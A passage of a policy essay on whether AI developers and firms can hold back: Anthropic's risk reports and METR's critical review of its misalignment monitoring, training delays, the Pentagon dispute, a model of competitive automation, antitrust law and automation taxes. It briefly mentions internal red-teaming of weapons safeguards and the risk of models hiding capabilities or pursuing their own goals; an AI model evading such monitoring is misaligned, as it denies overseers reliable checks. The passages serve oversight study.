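Anthropic largely replaced its commitment to pause with disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months, along with a roadmap of safety goals that it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal method of bypassing its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses in them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists this as completed in October 2026, almost three months early. Another goal, according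 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), is a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic chooses these goals and judges whether it has met them, which Williams and Freund compare to grading its own homework.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, helped to develop the idea of responsible scaling policies under its earlier name, ARC Evals. In October 2026 it published an outside review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued there that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals of their own, partly because they were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

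METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities. It had much less confidence in Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

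In the review, METR found a weakness that readers of the public report could not have seen, which shows that disclosure can work as a check. But the review cannot make Anthropic wait. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not yet capable enough to do much harm, there will be less reason for reassurance as they improve, and Anthropic no longer has a general commitment to stop when that happens.

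### A six-week delay

Anthropic held back on its own nine months after withdrawing its promise to pause. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

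Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay, because rumours were also circulating that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic was also under pressure from critics. Earlier that month, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

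The announcement also shows roughly how much more restraint Anthropic would accept under a common rule. Amodei proposed that every company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help develop the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own. Like Schelling's hockey players, it favours a much stricter rule for everyone than it will follow alone, though it also describes the shorter wait as an experiment.

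Amodei argues that even limited restraint can spread through a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Anthropic also agreed on its own to admit outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, and a White House accord later advocated similar steps for the industry. Amodei is not a neutral source, and the accord might have included those steps without Anthropic's example. But his account is plausible for practices that cost companies little and attract staff or customers. It is less so for delaying a new model for months, which would cost them much more.

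### The dispute with the Defense Department

In the same week it withdrew its promise to pause, Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions on how the US military could use its models. This case is more closely related to delegation, because one restriction concerned who decides whether to kill. The Defense Department had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and similar ones to OpenAI, Google and xAI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to require AI suppliers to permit any lawful use. Anthropic would not allow its models to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Amodei argued that current AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, but that a supplier should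 not decide which lawful uses were acceptable.

Anthropic let Hegseth's 27 February deadline pass. President Donald Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label associated with firms linked to foreign adversaries. Anthropic stood to lose much more than the contract, because Hegseth said that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal notice in March was narrower and covered contractors' use of Claude in their work for the department.

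The department had other suppliers. xAI had already accepted its terms for classified work, and OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of the deadline. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. A few days later, after public criticism, it strengthened the wording on surveillance. Anthropic's refusal may have made these limits easier to obtain, or at least harder for OpenAI to leave out. But OpenAI accepted the principle of any lawful use, so its limits relied more on existing law and policy.

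Anthropic sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and the supply-chain designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different law. Anthropic could therefore sell to other agencies while the litigation continued, but it remained excluded from Defense Department contracts.

The Defense Department used its buying power against restraint, unlike the imagined government department that bought insurance only from companies with human review. It could do this because it had several suppliers to choose from. Anthropic could afford to refuse because most of its customers were outside the government. Some members of the public rewarded it for refusing, and its Claude app reached the top of Apple's US download chart that weekend. A supplier that depended on military contracts would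 have had far more reason to accept the department's terms.

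## Can competitors agree among themselves to hold back?

A firm that would earn less by holding back alone may be willing to hold back if its rivals do too. The seven firms in the layoff model would each earn 45 wages more per 1,000 positions if they all automated 35 percent of their positions instead of 65 percent, so they have good reason to seek an agreement. But each firm would earn even more if it broke the agreement while the other six kept it.

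### Why the fourth firm leaves

Suppose some of the seven firms sign an agreement and choose the automation rate that maximises their combined profit, while the rest carry on as before. A firm on its own counts only its own share, ℓ/*N*, of the spending that each automated position destroys. In a group of *M* firms, each also counts the losses of the other members. As *The AI Layoff Trap* shows, the members then automate at a rate of

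(*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k*

With the example values, this is 70 percent minus 5 percentage points for each member. The table shows the resulting profits, in wages per 1,000 positions.

| Firms in the agreement | Members automate | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 16.25 |
| 2 | 60% | 17.50 | 21.25 |
| 3 | 55% | 21.25 | 31.25 |
| 4 | 50% | 27.50 | 46.25 |
| 5 | 45% | 36.25 | 66.25 |
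| 6 | 40% | 47.50 | 91.25 |
| 7 | 35% | 61.25 | – |

Outsiders free-ride and always earn more than members. A firm in a group of four leaves because it earns 27.50 by staying and 31.25 by leaving, after the other three relax their rate to 55 percent. In a group of three, a firm earns 21.25 whether it stays or leaves. A group of two holds together because a firm that left would drop from 17.50 to 16.25. So at most three firms stay.

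Adding more firms to the industry does not raise this limit. Each member of a group of *M* gains (*M* − 1)²/2 times (ℓ/*N*)²/*k* compared with having no agreement. A firm that leaves becomes an outsider to a group of *M* − 1 and gains (*M* − 1)(*M* − 2) times the same amount. Staying is therefore at least as good as leaving only if *M* is 3 or less.

The three firms each keep 100 people they would otherwise have replaced, or 300 in all. One firm could keep the same number by cutting its automation to 35 percent on its own, but it would lose 45 wages, whereas each of the three gains 5. In an industry of a hundred firms, a group of three would achieve almost nothing. Each member would cut its automation by 0.7 of a percentage point, which would lower the industry average by about 0.02 of a point.

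The economist Scott Barrett found the same limit for countries in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). In the version of his model closest to this one, each unit of pollution does the same harm, cleanup gets steadily more expensive, and at most three countries stay in a treaty. Other versions allow many members, but only when full cooperation would gain them little over acting separately. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence that an agreement restrains anyone.

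### When the threat of retaliation is enough

These calculations assume that members keep their word and that any firm that leaves does so openly. But a firm could stay in the agreement and secretly automate 65 percent. The other firms can try to deter this by threatening to retaliate, as the two insurers could.

Suppose all seven firms agree on 35 percent, and each threatens to return to 65 percent for good if it catches anyone cheating. A firm that cheats for a year earns 106.25 instead of 61.25, a gain of 45. If the others find out, it earns 16.25 instead of 61.25 in every later year, a loss of 45 a year.

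Let *p* be the chance that the others detect a cheat in any one year. Let *d* be the firm's patience, meaning the value it places today on one wage received next year. A loss of 45 a year starting next year is worth 45*d*/(1 − *d*) today, so the firm keeps to the agreement if

45 ≤ *p* × 45*d*/(1 − *d*)

which simplifies to *d* ≥ 1/(1 + *p*). If detection is certain, *d* has to be at least 0.5. If the chance of detection is 10 percent, *d* has to be at least 0.91.

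This is a special case of a condition that Ali Dasdan proves in *The Tragedy of Productivity*. Let *G* be what a player gains in one period by cheating while everyone else cooperates, and let *v* be what it gains each period when all cooperate rather than all defect. The threat works if *G*/*v* is no larger than *pd*/(1 − *d*). In the layoff model, *G* and *v* are equal for any number of firms, provided both automation rates lie between 0 and 1. In the seven-firm example, both are 45. Adding competitors therefore makes cheating more attractive only if it makes cheating harder to detect.

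The condition is easier to meet when the firm expects the agreement to last. A firm that requires a return of 10 percent a year has a *d* of about 0.91, so a 10 percent chance of detection is just enough to deter it from breaking the agreement. If there is also a one-in-five chance each year that a merger or a new technology makes the agreement irrelevant, *d* falls to about 0.73 and the necessary chance of detection rises to 37.5 percent.

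Retaliation also takes time. The other firms have to install AI systems and dismiss staff before they are back at 65 percent. If a cheat were certain to be caught but kept its advantage for three years, *d* would have to be at least 0.79 instead of 0.5. *The AI Layoff Trap* points out that retaliation cannot undo what the cheat has done, because automation involves large sunk costs and is hard to reverse. The other firms may also hesitate to retaliate, since returning to full competition also costs each of them 45 a year.

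Cheating is also hard to detect, because a firm's automation rate is an internal choice. Rivals could look for signs of it in their own sales, but one firm's cheating lowers each rival's sales by only 15 wages per 1,000 positions. If customers outside the sector spend 10 on the product and the full wage bill is 7, as in the earlier example, that drop is less than 1 percent of sales. A mild downturn could have the same effect, so firms that retaliated after every dip would soon destroy the agreement by accident. Dasdan's condition does not account for this possibility.

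Decision authority is even harder to observe than layoffs. If an insurer kept its reviewers but told them to approve everything the AI system recommended, its rivals might never learn that humans were no longer checking the decisions.

### Clauses, promises and auditors

Treaties often take effect only after a minimum number of countries have joined. The seven firms could likewise agree that no firm is bound unless all seven sign. A firm that refused would then earn 16.25 instead of 61.25, so all would sign. If six signatures were enough, one firm could stay out and earn 91.25 while the members earned 47.50, and each firm would try to be the one that stayed out.

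Requiring all seven signatures also has a weakness. If one firm refuses, the other six can give up on an agreement and earn 16.25 each, or write a new one without that firm and earn 47.50 each. A firm that expects them to write a new agreement has a strong incentive to refuse the original. The clause therefore works only if the six cannot easily replace the original agreement.

Conditional commitments solve a different problem, which is that nobody wants to go first. When a company promises to hold back only if every rival does, a single holdout can cancel the promise, as under the clause on matching careful competitors in Anthropic's policy. A promise that depends on only some rivals leaves the rest free to take customers from the companies that hold back.

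A shared auditor can make both devices more credible by raising the chance of detection. If that chance rises from 10 to 50 percent, the patience required falls from 0.91 to 0.67. An auditor can also find out whether a fall in sales has an innocent cause, and can inspect a firm without passing its trade secrets to competitors. To check the insurers, it would need to know how many reviewers they have, how often those reviewers overrule the AI system, and how long they spend on a claim.

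Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the most detailed proposal of this kind for AI developers. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes how it would work. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. They resume once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The auditor then does most of the monitoring that rivals would otherwise have to do themselves, though it still needs some way to penalise a developer that ignores it.

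### What AI companies have said and signed

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks from technology, asked all AI developers to pause training their most powerful models for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead attributes this to developers having no assurance that the others would pause too.

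Anthropic came closer to a conditional commitment in June 2026, when it wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. It predicted that it would do this but did not promise to. Anthropic also said that a useful pause would need several well-funded developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would have to agree in advance on what would start and end the pause and who would decide. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI had argued for a different approach the day before.

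By autumn, the leading companies sounded more united. On 12 September, Amodei called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the general direction within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, then dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, their statements were just a bid for rules that would favour them.

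Sacks had a point, since a company gives up nothing by publicly supporting a joint slowdown. Karpf noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. A leader can gain from an agreement that slows everyone equally, because it stays in front. That motive explains Musk's and Altman's support less well, though neither had yet given anything up. Public support also does not show whether a company would keep to an agreement that nobody enforced.

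One practice, admitting outside evaluators, did spread. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman called Anthropic's plan to do this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same. The plan did not require either company to give up a model or a customer.

On 29 September, the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord, titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", focuses on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Each company is to have an outside auditor assess its controls and a board committee review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called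 the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people might oversee it. The text left open whether the steps would later become law.

The accord fits Barrett's warning about long lists of signatories. Six fierce competitors could sign it because its steps let them keep competing at full speed. It could still be useful if the auditors were used to check compliance with a stricter agreement, since firms cannot make their own restraint depend on their rivals' behaviour unless someone can verify that behaviour.

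On 30 November, the leaders of the big AI companies spoke out again. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, under which each developer would prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, observed that there had been no new laws or real enforcement in the eleven weeks since Amodei's first essay. By early December, no leading developers had announced a signed agreement to pause if the others did.

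### What competition law allows

Some of the companies' caution may come from antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. But they condemn agreements to fix prices or limit output almost automatically, without considering the reasons for them. Felstead warns that a court could treat a joint pause as a limit on output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

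The seven firms would have a similar problem. If they cut automation from 65 to 35 percent and outside customers still spent 10, buyers would pay about 6 percent more for the same goods. A court might see the firms as a cartel that had agreed to keep its costs and prices up, and from the buyers' point of view the court would be right.

The legal risk depends on the form of the arrangement. A developer that decides for itself to pause, even under public pressure, has made no agreement and faces little risk. A formal pact among rivals carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a common auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Felstead points out that the commitments, notifications, checks and penalties that would make a pause effective are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

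A safety motive may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Catastrophic risks to outsiders might persuade a court to treat AI differently, but it would take a company years to find out. If the company lost, it could owe three times the damage it had caused. State attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

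Competitors may, however, jointly ask the government for a law that restricts them all. Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s, such lobbying does not violate the Sherman Act even if the law would reduce competition. The seven firms could therefore lawfully campaign together for a limit they could not lawfully set themselves.

European law has sometimes permitted more. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers, who held over 90 percent of the European market, to stop making and importing their least efficient models. The Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines. It counted this benefit to outsiders among its reasons for letting competitors restrict what they sold.

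In 2021 the same Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over exhaust-cleaning technology. The carmakers had agreed not to compete on cleaning emissions better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. The carmakers too had agreed to hold back, but their agreement limited protection for the public. AI developers could do the same by using safety meetings to agree on how few safeguards to adopt.

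This danger is one reason to be wary of a broad exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the AI companies' request for one a ruse. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety, which is true of measures it is willing to take alone. Felstead favours a narrow mechanism with conditions to prevent ordinary collusion. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had already opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The simplest solution would be a statute requiring every developer to stop at specified danger thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring, but Felstead thought in June that this was also the least likely in the near term.

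### A joint statement about encryption

Competitors can also hold back in parallel without promising each other anything. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the US government promptly, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also withholding their methods and strengthening safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

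Both companies gave up prestige by withholding the results, but each had strong reasons to withhold them whatever the other did. Their own systems rely on the same cryptography, which they said they were rushing to replace by the first half of 2027. Publishing a method of attack would also anger the government and their customers. This looks more like a case where restraint served each company's own interest than one where two rivals escaped a trap.

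The restraint had limits. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked the developers to pause this work and that it was unclear whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause. They defended continued testing as a way to give defenders time, and endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Google, which had also made progress according to VandeHei, did not join the statement.

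Anthropic withheld only the cryptographic findings that seemed more dangerous. Days earlier it had disclosed a new way to attack the mathematics behind newer encryption standards, which VandeHei and Allen report would take an impractical amount of computing power. Two companies and a government could coordinate on this partly because the dangerous information was easy to identify. An agreement about how much decision-making to give AI would lack such a clear boundary between what is safe and what is dangerous.

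### The chemical industry's attempt

The best-studied attempt by an entire industry to regulate itself began after gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The public blamed chemical companies in general, so each company now had a stake in how safely the others operated. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade group, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada a few years earlier.

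Every member of the association had to join the programme, which set out principles and detailed codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, transporting chemicals and preparing for emergencies. Companies reported their own progress to the association. At first no outsider checked these reports, and the association did not expel members that made little effort.

King and Lenox (2000) tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* by comparing members with other chemical companies from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. They used the US government's Toxics Release Inventory, in which plants report their emissions of listed chemicals, weighting the emissions by toxicity and allowing for each plant's size and industry. Members tended to be dirtier than comparable non-members before joining and improved more slowly afterwards. King and Lenox concluded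 that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because companies can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing what it requires.

A dirty company may join because it expects trouble, so simply comparing members with non-members could make the programme look worse than it is. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) tried to correct for this and still found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same economists, estimated that membership reduced accidents by more than two-thirds.

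This may be because a company bears much more of the cost of an accident, which can destroy its plant and halt production, than of routine emissions, which mostly harm its neighbours. Shared codes and advice may have helped companies do what was already in their interest. If so, an industry code for AI might prevent failures that embarrass the firms using AI, but do much less to prevent a gradual loss of human influence.

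In the mid-2000s the association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, began to require independent auditors to certify members' management systems. This answered the criticism that companies were assessing themselves. But the auditors checked whether a company had the required procedures, and certification did not require it to cut emissions by a given amount. The two 2013 studies use data that end in 2001, so they cannot show whether certification made the programme more effective.

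US nuclear power companies built a stronger system after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Their Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects and rates each plant and reports the results to the company's chief executive, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when setting premiums. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees credited the institute with large improvements in safety, but argued that it relied on the federal regulator, which could shut down a plant whose owner ignored its peers. The companies were also mostly regional monopolies at the time, so they did not lose customers to each other by spending more on safety.

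## Which laws, taxes and standards change what each firm does?

An agreement among competitors lasts only while each prefers to keep it. A law can make breaking it unprofitable, but many policies governments discuss in response to automation would not change any firm's decision to automate. To do that, a policy must change what a firm gains by delegating one more task or decision.

In the layoff model, a firm that automates one more position saves *s* in wages, loses ℓ/*N* in sales and pays *k*α to integrate the system. Its net gain is

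*s* − ℓ/*N* − *k*α

The firm keeps automating until this expression reaches zero, which happens at an automation rate of 65 percent with the example values. A policy can lower that rate only if it changes a term in the expression or adds a new one. *The AI Layoff Trap* compares the main policies on this basis, and the table applies its formulas to the seven firms.

| Policy | Each firm automates | Best joint rate | Gap |
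|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| A 25 percent tax on profits | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| A basic income | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Half of all profits go to workers | 64% | 35% | 29 points |
| Displaced workers recover 75 percent of their old wages | 68% | 57.5% | 11 points |
| A charge of 0.30 per automated position | 35% | 35% | None |

### Policies that leave the choice alone

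A profit tax reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion. Automating 65 percent of positions instead of 35 raises a firm's profit by 45 wages per 1,000 positions. If the government takes a quarter of all profits, that advantage falls to 33.75 wages, and the firm still automates 65 percent. Real corporate taxes are less neutral, because firms may deduct the cost of wages and equipment at different times.

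A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount whether or not they work. It raises spending on the firms' product, but each firm gets the same increase in sales however many positions it automates, so the payment doesn't change how many it chooses to automate. The payment would still help people who had lost their jobs.

Retraining does better because it raises η, the share of their old wages that displaced workers recover. Unemployment benefits have the same effect for as long as they last. In the table, though, firms automate slightly more when η rises. The gap narrows because layoffs destroy less spending, which raises the best joint rate. Both policies therefore help protect incomes, but neither reduces how much of the economy runs without people.

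If workers own part of the firms, they spend some of the profits on the product. Even if the firms gave their workers all the profits, they would still automate 61 percent, because workers would spend only half of that money on the product. No firm would share its profits just to increase its sales, because for each dollar it gave away, workers would spend 50 cents on the product and the firm would get back a seventh of that, or about 7 cents.

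### A charge for each automated position

A Pigouvian tax is a charge per unit of an activity equal to the harm that the unit does to others. Each automated position destroys 0.35 of spending, and the firm responsible already bears a seventh of that. The other six bear the rest, so the right charge is

ℓ(1 − 1/*N*) = 0.35 × 6/7 = 0.30

With the charge, a firm's net gain from one more automated position reaches zero at 35 percent. The firm does not have to care about its rivals or trust them.

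The firms might still oppose the charge. Each would pay 105 wages per 1,000 positions, and its profit would fall from 16 to −44. If the government returned the money to the firms in equal shares, regardless of how much each had automated, each would earn 61. But a government might prefer to spend it on people who lost their jobs. If it paid for retraining that raised η to 75 percent, the right charge would fall from 0.30 to about 0.11.

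The charge does not have to be exact to help. The firms' loss grows with the square of the gap between the charge and its ideal level of 0.30, so a charge of 0.15 would recover three-quarters of the loss. A charge of 0.45 would recover the same share, but firms would automate too little instead of too much. A charge of 0.60 would leave them as badly off as no charge.

A bigger danger is charging firms for automation when they already automate too little. *Choi & Connell* (TaxProf Blog, 2026) presents a paper in which Jonathan Choi and Paul Connell argue that any fixed AI tax policy is fragile because nobody knows whether AI will mostly replace workers or complement them. In the seven-firm example, if displaced workers moved into jobs that paid 20 percent more, the firms would automate too little and each lose about 4 wages per 1,000 positions. A charge of 0.30 would raise that loss to about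 74. A legislature could reduce the risk by tying the charge to what displaced workers actually earn.

These figures are also based on maximizing the firms' joint profit. A legislature that gave workers' income a quarter of the weight it gave profits would want the firms to automate only 17.5 percent, which would require a charge of 0.475. If AI became so cheap and easy to install that joint profit was highest with no workers, a charge could not increase that profit. For that case, *The AI Layoff Trap* recommends a profit tax that funds a basic income.

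### What would the government count?

To levy the charge, a tax office would need to know how many positions each firm had automated. Rivals cannot see this, but a tax office can demand payroll and purchasing records. It would still have to define what it was counting. "What counts as one robot?" asked Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026).

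Tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, are easier to count, but they don't measure how far a firm has replaced people with AI. Suppose one insurer gives its reviewers an AI assistant that they consult all day, and another replaces its reviewers with a system that reads each claim once. The first insurer has replaced nobody, but it may use more tokens and so pay more tax.

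A tax on layoffs would be closer to the harm. Three US states require employers to disclose AI's role in layoffs (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI by the end of November 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. These made up 21 percent of all the cuts it recorded in 2026. But employers decide which cause to report, and a tax on cuts attributed to AI would give them a reason to cite another one, or to shrink by not replacing people who leave.

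Most tax proposals do not address the problem directly, because they tax something other than automation. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists only four taxes that employers would pay for automating: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal tax treatment of labour and capital. The other thirty fall on data centres, chips, data, AI companies, or profits and wealth in general. Some of these would make AI more expensive for the firms that use it, which would slightly discourage automation along with every other use of AI.

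Governments could also stop subsidising automation. In the layoff model, a subsidy of 0.05 per position raises automation by 5 percentage points, so removing it works like a tax of the same size. South Korea reduced a subsidy of this kind, a tax credit for investment in automation. People often call this measure the first robot tax, though it did not charge anyone per robot.

People disagree about whether the US tax code favours automation. Representative Greg Casar argues on his office's website that an employer who replaces a worker with AI saves payroll taxes. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that usually favours lower taxes, replies that firms can deduct all of their workers' pay but cannot always deduct the full cost of their investments. That argument has been weaker since 2025, when Congress restored an immediate full deduction for most equipment.

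*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) raises a more general objection to taxing what firms use in production, which is that taxing productive investment makes the economy produce less. It recommends taxing the AI services that people buy for themselves instead. That advice suits a government that wants revenue. A corrective charge is meant to discourage something, so whether to follow the advice or impose the charge depends on whether the trap exists.

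### Firms that can leave

If only one of the seven firms had to pay the 0.30 charge, it would cut its automation to 35 percent and lose the same 45 wages as a firm that held back voluntarily. It would also pay 105 in tax. A country that taxes its own exporters puts them in this position against foreign rivals and may lead them to move abroad.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, warn that AI companies may move their computing to the countries with the lowest taxes. A data centre can serve customers almost anywhere, so a tax on computing is easy to escape. A charge on every household insurance policy sold in a country, based on how the insurer handles claims, would be much harder to escape because an insurer cannot move its customers. The tax office would have to check claims handling in other countries, but foreign and domestic insurers would face the same charge.

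### Tax proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several AI taxes but had not passed any. None of the main bills would charge a firm for each position it automates.

| Proposal | What it would tax | Effect on the gain from automating |
|---|---|---|
| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders, June 2026) | Half the stock of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, once | Almost none for firms that use AI |
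| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, August 2026) | Large AI companies' tokens or AI revenue, whichever is worth more | Some, if AI companies raise their prices |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly, September 2026) | Digital advertising, AI use, and AI companies' excess profits | Some, through the tax on use |

In a 2025 report, Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed excise taxes on automating technology, which would come closer to the charge in the model. The stock tax is instead meant to give the public a share of AI companies' profits, and Sanders would use the fund for dividends and public services.

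Rep. Greg Casar's bill comes closest to taxing displacement. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a firm would pay the tax itself if it cut workforce costs using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The rate would rise with unemployment. This resembles the economic model's implication that the tax should be higher when displaced workers recover less, although unemployment can rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The revenue would pay for jobs in areas such as housing and child care.

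Senator Mark Kelly's bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75 percent of previous wages for 26 weeks. That is the same replacement rate as in the table, but in the model displaced workers recover that share permanently. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that neither Kelly's bill nor Sanders's had a co-sponsor in late September. A bill by Senator Ron Wyden has more support, including from the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) reports that it would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Wyden's bill would help displaced workers but would not make firms automate less.

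In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, economists Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel argue that an AI tax cannot both slow AI and raise much money. They would rather tax income from capital more effectively. The example of the seven firms supports their first point. At 65 percent automation the charge would raise 195 wages per firm, but it leads firms to automate less, so it raises only 105. This shortfall is a problem for bills that promise both to slow layoffs and to pay for large new programmes, though not for a purely corrective tax.

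Taxes have political advantages in the United States. Faivre and Cen point out that the Senate can pass them by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other laws need 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. One poll that Ramzanali cites also found that 69 percent of working-class voters favoured taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI.

A charge for each automated position would not apply to a firm that hands decisions to AI but keeps its staff. For example, an insurer that kept every reviewer and told them to approve whatever the AI system recommended would owe nothing.

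### Making firms pay for mistakes

Liability law can affect decisions as well as jobs, because it makes a firm pay for the harm its decisions cause. In the earlier example, an insurer dropped a human check that cost 5 per claim once its AI system became so accurate that the check saved it only 3. If the insurer had to compensate every customer for the 1,000 that a wrong decision cost them, the check would save it 10.50 per claim, and it would keep the check whatever its rivals did.

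In practice, many wronged customers never find out, or decide that 1,000 is not worth a lawsuit. The insurer keeps the check only if more than about 27 percent of these customers recover their losses. If only a fifth do, a court could restore the incentive by awarding five times the loss, though judges and legislatures are often reluctant to allow that.

Liability also puts no competitor at a disadvantage, and courts need not wait for an industry to agree on a precaution. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that radio forecasts would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radio receivers then, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible device. A court could find that an insurer was negligent to drop human review even if every other insurer had done the same.

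Firms that use AI may try to shift the blame to the companies that sell it. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that US courts were letting claims against software vendors proceed, but that this "doesn't take the employer off the hook". He considers human review crucial in firing decisions. Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would remove some of the obstacles that outsiders face when they sue a developer over harm from its AI (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

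Lawsuits work badly when the harm has no particular victim. If six firms lay off workers who used to buy from a seventh, the seventh normally cannot sue them for the lost sales, since the law lets competitors cut their costs. Nobody can sue over a small reduction in the public's influence on the economy either, because a plaintiff would have to show who lost what and which firm caused it. Lawsuits also give firms too little reason to prevent catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A company with $1 billion in assets has no more reason to prevent a $100 billion disaster than a $1 billion one.

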